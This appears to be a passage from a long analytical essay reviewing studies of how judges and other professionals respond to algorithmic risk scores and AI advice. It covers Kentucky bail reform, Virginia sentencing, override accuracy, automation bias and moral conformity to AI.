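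Some of that gap is unrelated to the advice. "High risk" sounds worse than "moderate risk", and defendants just above the border were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both were also true before June 2011, when nobody got advice, and the gap was then 6.5 percentage points. Albright's first estimate of the effect of the advice is the difference between the two gaps, 6.2 percentage points. Judges waived money bail for 16% of defendants who scored 14, so this is an increase of about 40%.

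The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. This could distort the estimate, because some of the new leniency might come from judges hearing "moderate risk" for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been using the levels, Albright examined the border between low and moderate risk, where the advice was the same on both sides. The label alone made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the effect of the advice at the upper border is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

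Albright then looked at people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk points. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so a judge would have learned little from a label or advice. Yet judges waived money bail for them about 15 percentage points more often after the law took effect, up from 66%.

This last result also answers the objection that judges may be changing their beliefs about risk. "Moderate risk" could mean a 10% or a 40% chance of misconduct, so a judge who learns that the legislature wants moderate-risk defendants released might infer that the risk is lower than it sounds. That could explain some of the leniency near the border, but it is a poor explanation for leniency towards someone with a clean record and a minor charge.

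### Whether the reason was blame

The Kentucky study makes it very likely that advice can change decisions without changing beliefs about risk, but it is less clear that blame was the reason. In McKay's account of the study, Albright suggests that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". But a judge might also have followed the advice out of respect for the law, or because the legislature had persuaded them that money bail does more harm than good. Such persuasion would change the judge's weights, but it would not be crowding out, because elected politicians made the change openly. Albright's own summaries allow more than one reading, since one attributes the effect to lower liability and another describes it more broadly as working through preferences as well as predictions.

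Esthappan's interviews with judges elsewhere support the liability reading. The judges worried about releasing someone who then hurt a person and appeared on the news. In one county they had a rule, named after the local newspaper, that you don't want to be in tomorrow's paper for today's decision. One judge admitted to sometimes using a score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". When a score was politically unhelpful, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and decided on other grounds. Esthappan found that being harsher than the score suggested did not hurt them politically.

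Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people followed advice to grant bail more readily than advice to deny it. People in an experiment don't face press criticism for their decisions, so something other than fear of blame may explain at least some of the appeal of lenient advice.

### Why advice can favour mercy

The Kentucky advice was built on a risk score, but it made judges more lenient. The liability reading explains how, whereas the crowding-out view would lead us to expect a tool built around risk to make judges harsher or more preoccupied with risk.

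The judge in the earlier illustration has a threshold of 35%, set by values of 35 for detention and 100 for misconduct. Suppose this judge also fears a scandal if a released defendant commits a crime, and counts it as another 40. The threshold falls to 35/140, or 25%, and a defendant with a 28% risk stays in jail. If advice to release moves half of the blame to the legislature, the scandal counts as 20, the threshold rises to 35/120, or about 29%, and the same defendant is released.

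The advice has made it safer for this judge to act on the value the judge already gave liberty, but has not increased that value. Without the advice, fear of blame made the judge less likely to act on it. Defenders of these tools can fairly count this as a case where changing what influences a judge corrects a distortion that no machine caused.

The Kentucky advice was not quite merciful, because mercy responds to the particular person. The advice was the same for every low-risk and moderate-risk defendant, including those with no dependents, and it did not protect judges from blame for releasing a high-risk defendant with a sick child. It protected the liberty of a large group and made mercy easier for judges only when the defendant belonged to that group.

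It is also uncertain whether Kentucky's law kept many people out of jail. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory. But a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, concludes that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Both findings can be true, because some people released without bail could have paid it and gone home anyway. The initial rise may also not have lasted. An evaluation that Esthappan cites found that Kentucky judges' use of the tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support for it faded.

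The same mechanism can also favour detention, if the advice is harsh or if releasing someone means going against a high score. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained partly that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Albright also describes David Hausman's study of US immigration detention, in which release rates halved after the authorities removed recommendations to release. The predictions changed at the same time, so the study cannot show how much of the fall came from removing the recommendations.

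### Judges before an election

Elections change how much a judge has to lose without changing anything about the defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, compared bail judges who were up for re-election with judges who were not. Their data cover 38,953 hearings held by 55 judges between late 2016 and mid-2019, and 17 of those judges faced re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of cases, and over the whole period the judges released two-thirds of those defendants.

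Just before the election, judges who were on the ballot became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards their decisions returned to normal. The election probably raised the cost of being wrong, because opponents could use a crime by someone whom an algorithm had said to detain in attack advertisements. A change in how much the judges believed the algorithm or valued liberty would be unlikely to disappear after a few months.

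But the algorithm may have had little effect. Prison Legal News describes research on more than 22,000 sentences from the 1990s, which found that judges gave sentences 12 to 16 months longer just before elections, with no algorithm involved. Judges who become harsher will detain more high-risk defendants, so they will more often appear to follow advice to detain. To show that the advice mattered, a study would need to compare the decisions of judges facing election with and without the advice.

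Angelova and colleagues wondered whether public scrutiny would lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively. Judges detained more people before elections, but misconduct before trial, such as crimes or missed court dates, hardly changed. This makes it hard to defend the extra harshness as a useful correction.

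## Whether people who overrule the tool do so for moral reasons

A judge who goes against a tool's advice may be showing mercy, correcting a mistake, acting on prejudice or trying to avoid bad publicity. Officials who rely on human oversight to protect moral considerations are mostly thinking of mercy.

How often people override a tool doesn't show why they do it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore the state's sentencing tool. It describes this as professional resistance that distrust of such tools cannot explain. US immigration officers almost never overrode their tool when it recommended detention, and *Risk Assessment as Policy* suggests that they may have lacked the independence to do so. Neither rate is much evidence of whether mercy motivated the judges or officers. Researchers have learned more by asking who benefits from overrides,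 and whether the results are better or worse than the tool's.

### Virginia's advice to keep people out of prison

Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also aimed to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation or another lighter punishment. From July 2002, courts across the state used a risk score to identify candidates. The score was used for people who had drug, theft or fraud convictions, had no violent convictions, and would have been recommended for jail or prison under the ordinary guidelines. If a defendant's points fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended diversion.

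The tool counted youth heavily against defendants. In the version that courts used until 2013, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous adult terms in jail or prison added only nine. Judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency, so they were especially likely to disagree with its scores for young defendants.

To see whether judges paid attention to the box, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with defendants just above it. The two groups had nearly the same record and circumstances, but only those below the cutoff had the recommendation. Those above it were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published version gives the difference in sentence length as 1.75 months.

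The advice influenced judges, but they diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and over the years that share fell to between 35% and 40%. Stevenson and Doleac cite a survey in which one Virginia judge likened using the tool to going to a psychic, and 38% of judges said they relied mainly on their own experience.

The cutoff comparison cannot show what sentencing would have been like without the tool, because everyone in it had a score. To estimate that, Stevenson and Doleac used a before-and-after comparison. They measured how sentences changed for eligible defendants when the tool was introduced. To remove changes that affected everybody, they then subtracted the change over the same period for defendants the tool did not cover, such as those convicted of assault or burglary.

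On average, the tool did not change how many people went to jail or prison, but it changed who went. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest, but reoffending did not fall.

Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older defendants. In their simulation, the gap would have grown by 15 points if judges had fully complied with the tool.

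### How much leniency survived

People who trust human oversight can point out that judges prevented 11 of those 15 points. The tool's scores counted youth as a sign of danger, but judges kept treating it partly as an excuse, and most of the traditional leniency survived. People who fear crowding out can cite the other 4 points, because young defendants lost ground even though no legislator voted to be harsher on 20-year-olds and the reform's stated purpose was to send fewer people to prison.

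Both readings are fair, but the 15-point figure depends on the definition of full compliance. The appendix to the published version uses four definitions, which give increases of 8 to 16 points. By those figures, about half to three-quarters of the leniency remained.

These figures are also relative. Full compliance would have sent many more people home, including young people. The appendix gives the change for all eligible defendants under each definition, and about 27% of those defendants were young, which allows a rough estimate of the change for each age group. The table shows the implied change in the incarceration rate, in percentage points, for two of the definitions.

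| What judges do | All eligible | Under 23 | 23 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow advice to divert, and sentence everyone else as they did | −19 | −10 | −23 |
| Always follow advice to divert, and give everyone else the average sentence for their score and guidelines | −7 | +4 | −12 |

Under the first definition, young people would still have gained, but less than older people. They would have lost only if compliance had also stopped judges from making exceptions for young people above the cutoff. Complying with the tool did not require this, because it recommended diversion for some people and left the others to the ordinary guidelines.

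Judges in Virginia were sometimes more lenient than the tool, but overall they took away more liberty than following its advice would have. They made exceptions for young people with high scores. They also refused to divert most people with low scores from jail or prison, including some who were young. If they had kept their own exceptions and accepted all of the tool's lenient advice, far fewer people would have been incarcerated. Some of the refusals may have had good reasons, such as what the offender deserved.

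### Who benefited from judges' discretion

In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac describe the judges' departures from the tool as systematic and "suggestive of alternative objectives". The appendix shows whom they favoured. It compares people with the same risk score and the same sentence under the guidelines, before the same judge. It also allows for a second estimate of risk, which the researchers built themselves and which takes race into account. Converted to percentages, the differences are:

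| Defendant | Sentence, compared with similar defendants |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges see young people as less to blame or more easily harmed by prison, worry about separating women from their children, and sympathise with people who sell drugs because they are poor. These would be moral reasons. But the same judges, using the same discretion, also gave longer sentences to Black defendants, and nobody has offered a moral reason for that.

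The 2019 working paper by Stevenson and Doleac offers modest evidence that judges were not acting on knowledge about risk that the tool had missed. Once the researchers allowed for the official score, their own risk estimate did not predict who was diverted. The evidence is only modest because their estimate used much the same records as the tool, and a judge's private knowledge would come from elsewhere.

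Another explanation seems to me to deserve more weight than it usually gets.

Youth and unemployment both add points to the score. If a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old have the same total, more of the 40-year-old's points must come from other things, often a criminal record. A judge who cares only about the record would then be gentler with the 20-year-old without considering age. Comparing people with the same guidelines sentence removes some of this effect, but probably not all. Punishing people for what they have done is still a moral reason, although it is based on desert rather than mercy. This explanation does not work for leniency toward women, because being male adds points.

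It is also unclear whether these reasons were the judge's, because most felony convictions in Virginia follow guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence before the judge sees the case.

The case that judges overrule the tool for moral reasons is strongest when they show leniency to young defendants, such as a 19-year-old, because they are following a long public tradition that legislatures have endorsed. Every US state has a separate justice system for children, and states such as Florida, Georgia and New Jersey have special provisions for young offenders in adult courts.

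The main evidence on the other side concerns race. According to a revised abstract of the working paper, judges were more likely to follow the tool's lenient advice when the defendant was white. Across the state, this did not widen the racial gap in sentencing, which was already large. But the 2019 version also reports separate results for the judges who responded most to the tool, meaning those whose sentences jumped most at the cutoff. In their courts, Black defendants' sentences became about 17% longer relative to white defendants' after the tool arrived, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges made more exceptions for white defendants with high scores.

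Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, because judges who respond more to the tool may differ from other judges in other ways. These judges protected young defendants about as much as other judges did. So they seem to have used the tool more while remaining lenient towards the young and continuing to treat Black defendants unequally.

The effects of Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders suggest that fear of blame also motivates judges. The tool could only recommend longer sentences, but after Virginia introduced it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told the researchers that a low score would protect them from blame if a lenient sentence went wrong. Such leniency may let a judge act on a moral view, as in Kentucky, but it depends on the judge's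 fear of blame as well as on the offender.

### Overrides where only risk may count

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

"Worse" here means that more of the people the judges released committed misconduct, by missing court or being arrested again. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen which 80 to release. Being more lenient than the algorithm therefore doesn't count against a judge. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points,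 or 15%.

The comparison accounts for a judge's general leniency but not for mercy towards a particular person. If a judge releases a child's only carer instead of a safer defendant, the study counts that as a mistake, so the problem of omitted payoffs applies here too. A judge whose overrides had nothing to do with risk would do about as well as a random number generator, whether the reason was mercy, prejudice or mood.

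In this city, though, judges could not legally justify an override as mercy. At bail, they may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and they are told not to pursue other aims. Virginia's judges were sentencing people, so they could also consider blame, punishment and rehabilitation. Angelova and colleagues measured how well judges do the only job the law gives them at bail, while Stevenson and Doleac observed judges who had several legitimate aims, so a finding that overrides make predictions worse does not show that they make sentences worse.

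There are also reasons to doubt that hidden mercy explains most of the poor results. Angelova and colleagues found much the same pattern within groups of defendants of similar age, race, education and severity of charge, so leniency towards the young as a group cannot explain it. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, and mercy does not explain that change because nothing the low-risk defendants did caused it.

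The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They had about the same experience and politics as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey about when to require money bail, they gave far more importance to a defendant's mental health, addiction and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more to demographic facts such as race. The survey does not show whether the weaker judges counted race against Black defendants or were trying to correct for unfairness. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling.

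A merciful judge would also want to know about mental health, addiction and poverty. At least in this city, the judges who paid attention to these facts made better predictions, so looking closely at a person's circumstances need not make predictions less accurate.

### A poorer defendant and a richer one

In Skeem, Scurich and Monahan's experiment, 340 judges each read one of four versions of a case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in the defendant's social class and in whether they included risk assessment information. That information made judges harsher on the poorer defendant and more lenient on the richer one. Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice* reproduces the study's abstract.

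Poverty mattered more to judges when they had the score. The researchers had tentatively expected social class to matter by the same amount with or without it. If judges had been using poverty as a rough guide to risk, a direct estimate of risk should have made poverty matter less.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the risk information may have triggered negative stereotypes about poor people. Another possibility is that poverty, like youth, can count for or against a defendant. Judges may see a poor defendant as someone with fewer choices when they think about blame, and as someone likely to reoffend when they think about risk. If the score shifted judges' attention from blame to risk, it led them to give less weight to the defendant's need. The experiment cannot distinguish this from stereotyping, because it recorded the judges' sentences but not how they saw the defendant.

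Either way, the judges had full discretion and the score was no harsher on the poorer defendant, so the inequality came from how the judges used the score. In Virginia, by contrast, judges were somewhat more lenient with unemployed defendants than their scores implied, so the result may not hold in real courts, where judges know much more about a defendant than a short description provides.

### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

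Judges rarely know whether a tool is biased. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested what happens when people do know. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites this experiment with lending and human resources professionals.

The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, among other facts, and favoured men and Germans. A "fair" model left both out. Then 1,411 professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the fair AI, the generic AI, or no AI. They earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well. The researchers told those with the generic AI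 that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not help. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without any AI, they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

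Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, the participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Blind obedience therefore cannot be the explanation. The participants often overrode the AI, but their overrides did not cancel its bias, so a high override rate does not show that people are protecting fairness.

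One result counts against crowding out. Before choosing, participants rated how much each characteristic mattered to them. These preferences influenced their choices by the same amount whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI, even though the advice shifted their decisions. But the preferences were about things like education, age and nationality, and few were moral. Participants also saw a table of their own preferences before they began, which may have kept those preferences in mind and does not happen in real workplaces.

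In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also believed they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than an AI, and asked for clearer guidance about when to override it. If an employer wants overseers to protect fairness, it probably has to tell them this is part of the job.

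### Colleges, bail hearings and child protection

In the 2022 admissions round at a selective US university, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which one's score the officers would see. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For these applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

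Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. That is plausible, since officers also read essays and recommendation letters, but the estimate is imprecise. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 0.42 percentage points raises their admission rate by about a tenth. The margin of error allows for anything from a small decrease to an increase of about a quarter.

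The experiment also provides little evidence about moral considerations. Every applicant had a score, so it could not test whether having one at all made officers give less weight to hardship. It does show that experienced people may not be swayed much by the number itself when they have plenty of other information and the score comes with no recommendation.

Professionals can also add information that an algorithm lacks. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who used a system that flagged students at risk of failing. The researchers matched students with similar university records and checked whether the help advisers gave still predicted how the students fared. Five of the 20 kinds of help did, and these made up 67% of everything the advisers did. The advisers' notes mention money trouble and personal circumstances.

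Schechtman and colleagues say that this test is necessary but not sufficient to show expertise. A student who asks for help with next term's timetable is probably planning to stay, whatever the adviser does. The researchers also had no record of the risk predictions, so they could not see when advisers departed from them. Advising is also a much easier test of whether people respond to need than judging is. An adviser can help a student who is short of money without taking anything from anyone else, but a judge who learns that a defendant is short of money may have to weigh that against someone's safety.

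In a randomized trial of Dane County's Public Safety Assessment, judges saw the assessment in some cases and not in others. Lee and colleagues' summary says the assessment had little overall effect on the judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The researchers who ran the trial also found that the assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the assessment or with a language model would have made them less accurate. How human judgement compares with a tool depends on the tool and on the judges, so the 90% figure from the mid-Atlantic city may not apply elsewhere. But this comparison is again based on accuracy, so it cannot show whether judges who departed from the assessment had moral reasons.

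The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff use a screening tool to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Lee and colleagues describe two studies of the tool. Cheng and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward, and that the staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

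So people sometimes do what advocates of human oversight hope for. But De-Arteaga's result is about catching errors, which is part of the prediction step. Cheng's is closer to a moral consideration, because the staff's decisions were more equal than the tool's. This would be a clear gain if the extra investigations of Black families that the staff avoided were unnecessary. If some would have uncovered abuse, greater equality left those children worse off. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which is true.

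Judges in Kentucky did the opposite. Lee and colleagues note that, in Albright's study, judges were more likely to override lenient advice for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Human discretion widened a racial gap in Kentucky but narrowed one in the other place, although both tools left the final decision to a person.

### How to tell mercy from bias

An institution that wants to protect moral overrides and discourage biased ones could start by asking people to record their reasons. Virginia already requires judges to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but this rule discourages leniency. Judges must explain a decision to divert a defendant above the risk cutoff, but not a refusal to divert a low-risk defendant, because the guidelines allow either diversion or the ordinary jail or prison sentence in low-risk cases. Requiring a reason for both decisions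 would at least remove the incentive to be harsh.

People do not always know or admit why they decided something, so their written reasons are limited evidence of their motives. Judges in Esthappan's interviews cited a score when it was useful and set it aside when it was not. People can also avoid using the tool, which leaves no advice to override. In Virginia, only about 70% of apparently eligible defendants had a risk assessment, and officials told Stevenson and Doleac that an assessment was less likely when the prosecutor had already agreed a fixed sentence.

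Reasons become more useful when someone compares them across many cases. Suppose that a court records whether each defendant is a child's only carer, and that judges divert these shares of high-risk defendants (the numbers are invented):

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Only carer for a child | 40% | 25% |
| Not a carer | 15% | 15% |

Caring for a child raises the chance of diversion by 25 percentage points for white defendants and by 10 for Black defendants. The judges are responding to a real moral reason but applying it unequally. The better response is to keep the exception for carers and make sure that Black parents get it too, rather than take away the judges' discretion, as an auditor who looked only for bias might recommend. An auditor who looked only for mercy would overlook the unequal treatment.

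The same comparison would help explain Virginia judges' leniency towards women. If judges are thinking about children, they should be more lenient with mothers than with other women, and about as lenient with fathers raising children alone as with mothers. They are probably relying on a stereotype if they are more lenient with all women and with no fathers. The Virginia data do not record who had children, so nobody can use them to make this comparison. An auditor would also need to pool many judges' decisions, since one judge may see only a few such parents in a year, and check that the groups did not differ in other relevant ways.

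Timing can also reveal a bad reason, because a reason about the defendant should not depend on unrelated events. If a judge stops making exceptions for carers in the weeks after someone else's crime, or just before an election, something other than the carers' circumstances explains the change.

None of this helps unless people know which reasons are allowed. The law can name them, as many states do with youth, which makes it possible to tell whether an override was mercy or a mistake. At bail in the mid-Atlantic city, releasing a parent for the child's sake is improper, even if it is kind, unless having the child makes the parent more likely to return to court. But a complete list would defeat the purpose of having a person decide, because no legislature will anticipate every relevant circumstance, such as a parent whose child has an operation on Thursday. A court could list the common reasons,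 allow others if they are explained in writing, and check periodically who benefits from them.

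## Whether people keep reasoning morally and feel responsible

A judge who overrules a tool out of mercy has noticed a reason the tool left out and treated the decision as their own. Automated advice could weaken either habit. People who work with a machine might feel less responsible for what happens, or stop thinking a case through because the machine has already given an answer. They might also keep up both habits at first but lose the ability after years of following advice. Any of these can happen without the others, so an official may feel fully responsible for a decision they made without reading the file.

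### Feeling responsible for a drone

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to watch over a simulated delivery drone. Each participant saw ten short flight videos in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the first nine rounds, the right action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

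People who had only one available action felt much less responsible than people who had two, four or six. They also felt they had understood less and done less to cause the crash. The other three groups did not differ significantly, so people needed some choice to feel responsible, but two options were enough.

The people with one action also made better decisions, which is unsurprising because the one action left to them in the first nine rounds was always correct. More surprisingly, cutting the options from six to two did not improve accuracy, perhaps because the AI removed actions that few people would have chosen anyway. Only the restriction to one action made the drone safer, and it left the human with nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to require a human at all in such a case.

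It is unclear whether people with only one option blamed the AI instead. According to the paper's abstract, the number of options did not change how responsible people held the AI, but the paper's results include a significant difference between having one option and having six.

In the tenth round, no action could have saved the drone, but people who had chosen from two or more actions still felt more responsible than those who had only one. The feeling seems to depend on having a choice, even if the choice makes no difference. An organisation could keep its overseers feeling responsible by giving them options that don't affect the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices", which would put overseers in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for failures they could not control.

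A bail judge can always detain or release, so the drone result suggests that judges will still feel responsible when a tool recommends one of the two. The result is more worrying for workplaces like the Polish job centres where managers banned overrides, which left advisers with only one action. But the participants were not trained overseers, no real drone could crash, and nobody had to weigh one value against another. A judge could feel fully responsible for a bail decision without considering how it would affect the defendant's child.

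### The moral buffer

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) argues that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a tool that helps hospitals judge when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it, but Cummings feared that overworked staff would come to treat its output as a rule and tell themselves that the computer had decided to turn off the life support. Another example is a military program for planning missile strikes, in which a cheerful cartoon dog offers help.

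Much of Cummings's evidence is about distance. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told people to give someone else what they believed were electric shocks. 70% refused when they could see the other person, but only 35% refused when they couldn't. But distance is separate from advice. A Kentucky judge who rules by phone is far from the defendant with or without a risk score, while a doctor who uses APACHE may be at the bedside. Cummings also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. None of this evidence tests whether people decide differently when they have a buffer.

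Cummings accepts that doctors, police officers and soldiers need some emotional distance to do their jobs. A doctor might keep a dying patient on a ventilator, against the patient's wishes, because turning it off would feel like killing someone. If an automated score makes that feeling easier to bear, the doctor may do what the patient wanted. Easing the doctor's distress need not make the doctor give less weight to the patient's interests. Something similar may have happened in Kentucky, where advice that probably took some of the blame off judges made them more lenient. Emotional distance does harm if it also stops the doctor from thinking about the patient, and Cummings's examples don't show how often that happens.

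Some evidence suggests that responsibility affects how carefully people think. Cummings describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people flew a simulated aircraft with automated help. Those who knew they would have to justify their performance made fewer of the errors that come from trusting the automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that this worked only when people were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, and not when they were accountable for one of the other tasks in the simulator. People seem to check what they expect to answer for. If so, a judge who answers only for missed court dates will check the risk estimate carefully, but may think no harder about what jail would do to the defendant.

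### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows a machine's cue without checking readily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person has seen that evidence and follows the cue anyway. The absence of an alert can also be a cue, as when a pilot fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alarm has sounded.

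In one experiment, pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Seventy-five percent of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. Other cockpit instruments showed that the advice was wrong. Pilots who shut down the good engine without looking at those instruments showed weak automation bias, and those who did so after reading them showed strong automation bias.

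Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the weak kind with a study of 120 final-year medical students who wrote prescriptions with computer support. When the support gave bad advice, the students made many more mistakes than they did without support, partly because they looked up less of the information that would have exposed the error.

For the strong kind, they cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without an AI system. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. This made the estimate better in 29 cases and worse in 38. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

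The two kinds of bias deserve different criticism. A person who doesn't check the advice is negligent, like a driver who changes lanes without looking in the mirror. If they check, find a good reason to reject the advice and follow the advice anyway, they have been careful enough to find the reason but have deferred to the machine on a question they were there to answer.

Deferring may be sensible, because a pathologist who disagrees with an AI that is usually better should often assume that the AI is right. Rosbach's figures don't settle whether it is, since a split of 29 to 38 could easily be chance, and switching may have done no harm overall. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is misplaced whenever it goes beyond what the system can do, however unsure of themselves people are. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy,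 but the scoring system labels the applicant high risk. The officer defers to the system because it has generally been accurate, despite knowing that its data include too few people with such incomes, which is a specific reason to distrust this score.

They also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people decided whether to cooperate with a stranger in a game. Among those who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice to cooperate was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect. This is better evidence of undue deference than the pathology study, because it shows that the label alone can outweigh people's own assessment.

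### Why deferring on a moral question is worse

Jovchevski and colleagues think strong automation bias is also a moral failure when lives or basic interests are at stake. One reason to have a person decide whether to kill someone in war, for example, is that a person can recognise what a human life is worth. That person owes an explanation of why the act was right. Saying "I thought the target was wrong, but the system is usually reliable" explains why the operator trusted the system but doesn't justify the strike. They even say that an error from this kind of deference is more troubling than the same error by a machine that had official authority to decide. The victim might disagree, being no better off either way, but the claim makes sense as a criticism of the operator, who accepted a duty and did not carry it out.

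The argument works better for the decision step than for the prediction step. Suppose a tool recommends detaining a defendant who is the only carer for a small child. One judge never reads the page that mentions the child. A second judge reads it, concludes that release would be right, and detains the defendant anyway because the tool has a good record. That record consists of predictions about missed court dates, so it gives the judge a reason to trust the tool on whether this parent will return to court, but not on whether the risk justifies leaving a child without a carer. Nobody has checked the tool's answers to that second question, and nobody could. A pathologist who defers to an AI about tumour cells, by contrast, is relying on its record on the same question.

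A third judge reads about the child and checks the risk estimate, but the score has made risk seem more important, so the judge sincerely concludes that detention is right. Neither kind of bias covers this case, because the judge has not neglected any evidence or deferred to anyone. Training people to check a tool's output would help the first judge and might help the second, but the third would pass every check. Crowding out is therefore harder to detect than automation bias, and the experiments on pilots and pathologists provide little evidence about how common it is.

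### Moral dilemmas with a machine in the room

Language models, unlike risk scores, often give moral advice. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted a classic peer-pressure experiment to test whether such advice changes people's moral judgements. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group answered alone. A second answered on a video call after hearing several other people, all working for the researchers, give the same answer. A third heard the answer from what they believed was an AI, and a fourth also heard the supposed AI give a sentence or two of reasoning, such as that one option "preserves more lives". In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what people would normally say.

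The researchers measured how far people's answers were from the scripted ones, so a lower number means more conformity.

| Who gave the scripted answer | Average distance from it |
|---|---|
| A group of people | 1.12 |
| An AI that gave reasons | 1.23 |
| An AI that gave no reasons | 1.56 |

The AI that gave reasons influenced people significantly more than the AI that gave none. Its influence did not differ significantly from that of the group of people. But each condition had only about 41 participants, so the experiment could have missed a substantial difference, and "similar to peer pressure" is a rough description.

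Venerina and colleagues conclude that the group changed what people said, while the AI changed what they thought. Participants answered aloud and then wrote their answers down privately. Among those who faced the group of people, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with fewer than 3% among those who heard the AI's reasons. The conclusion is plausible, since people don't need to be polite to a machine. But participants wrote their answers straight after speaking, and the researchers did not ask them again later, so the change in what they thought may not have lasted.

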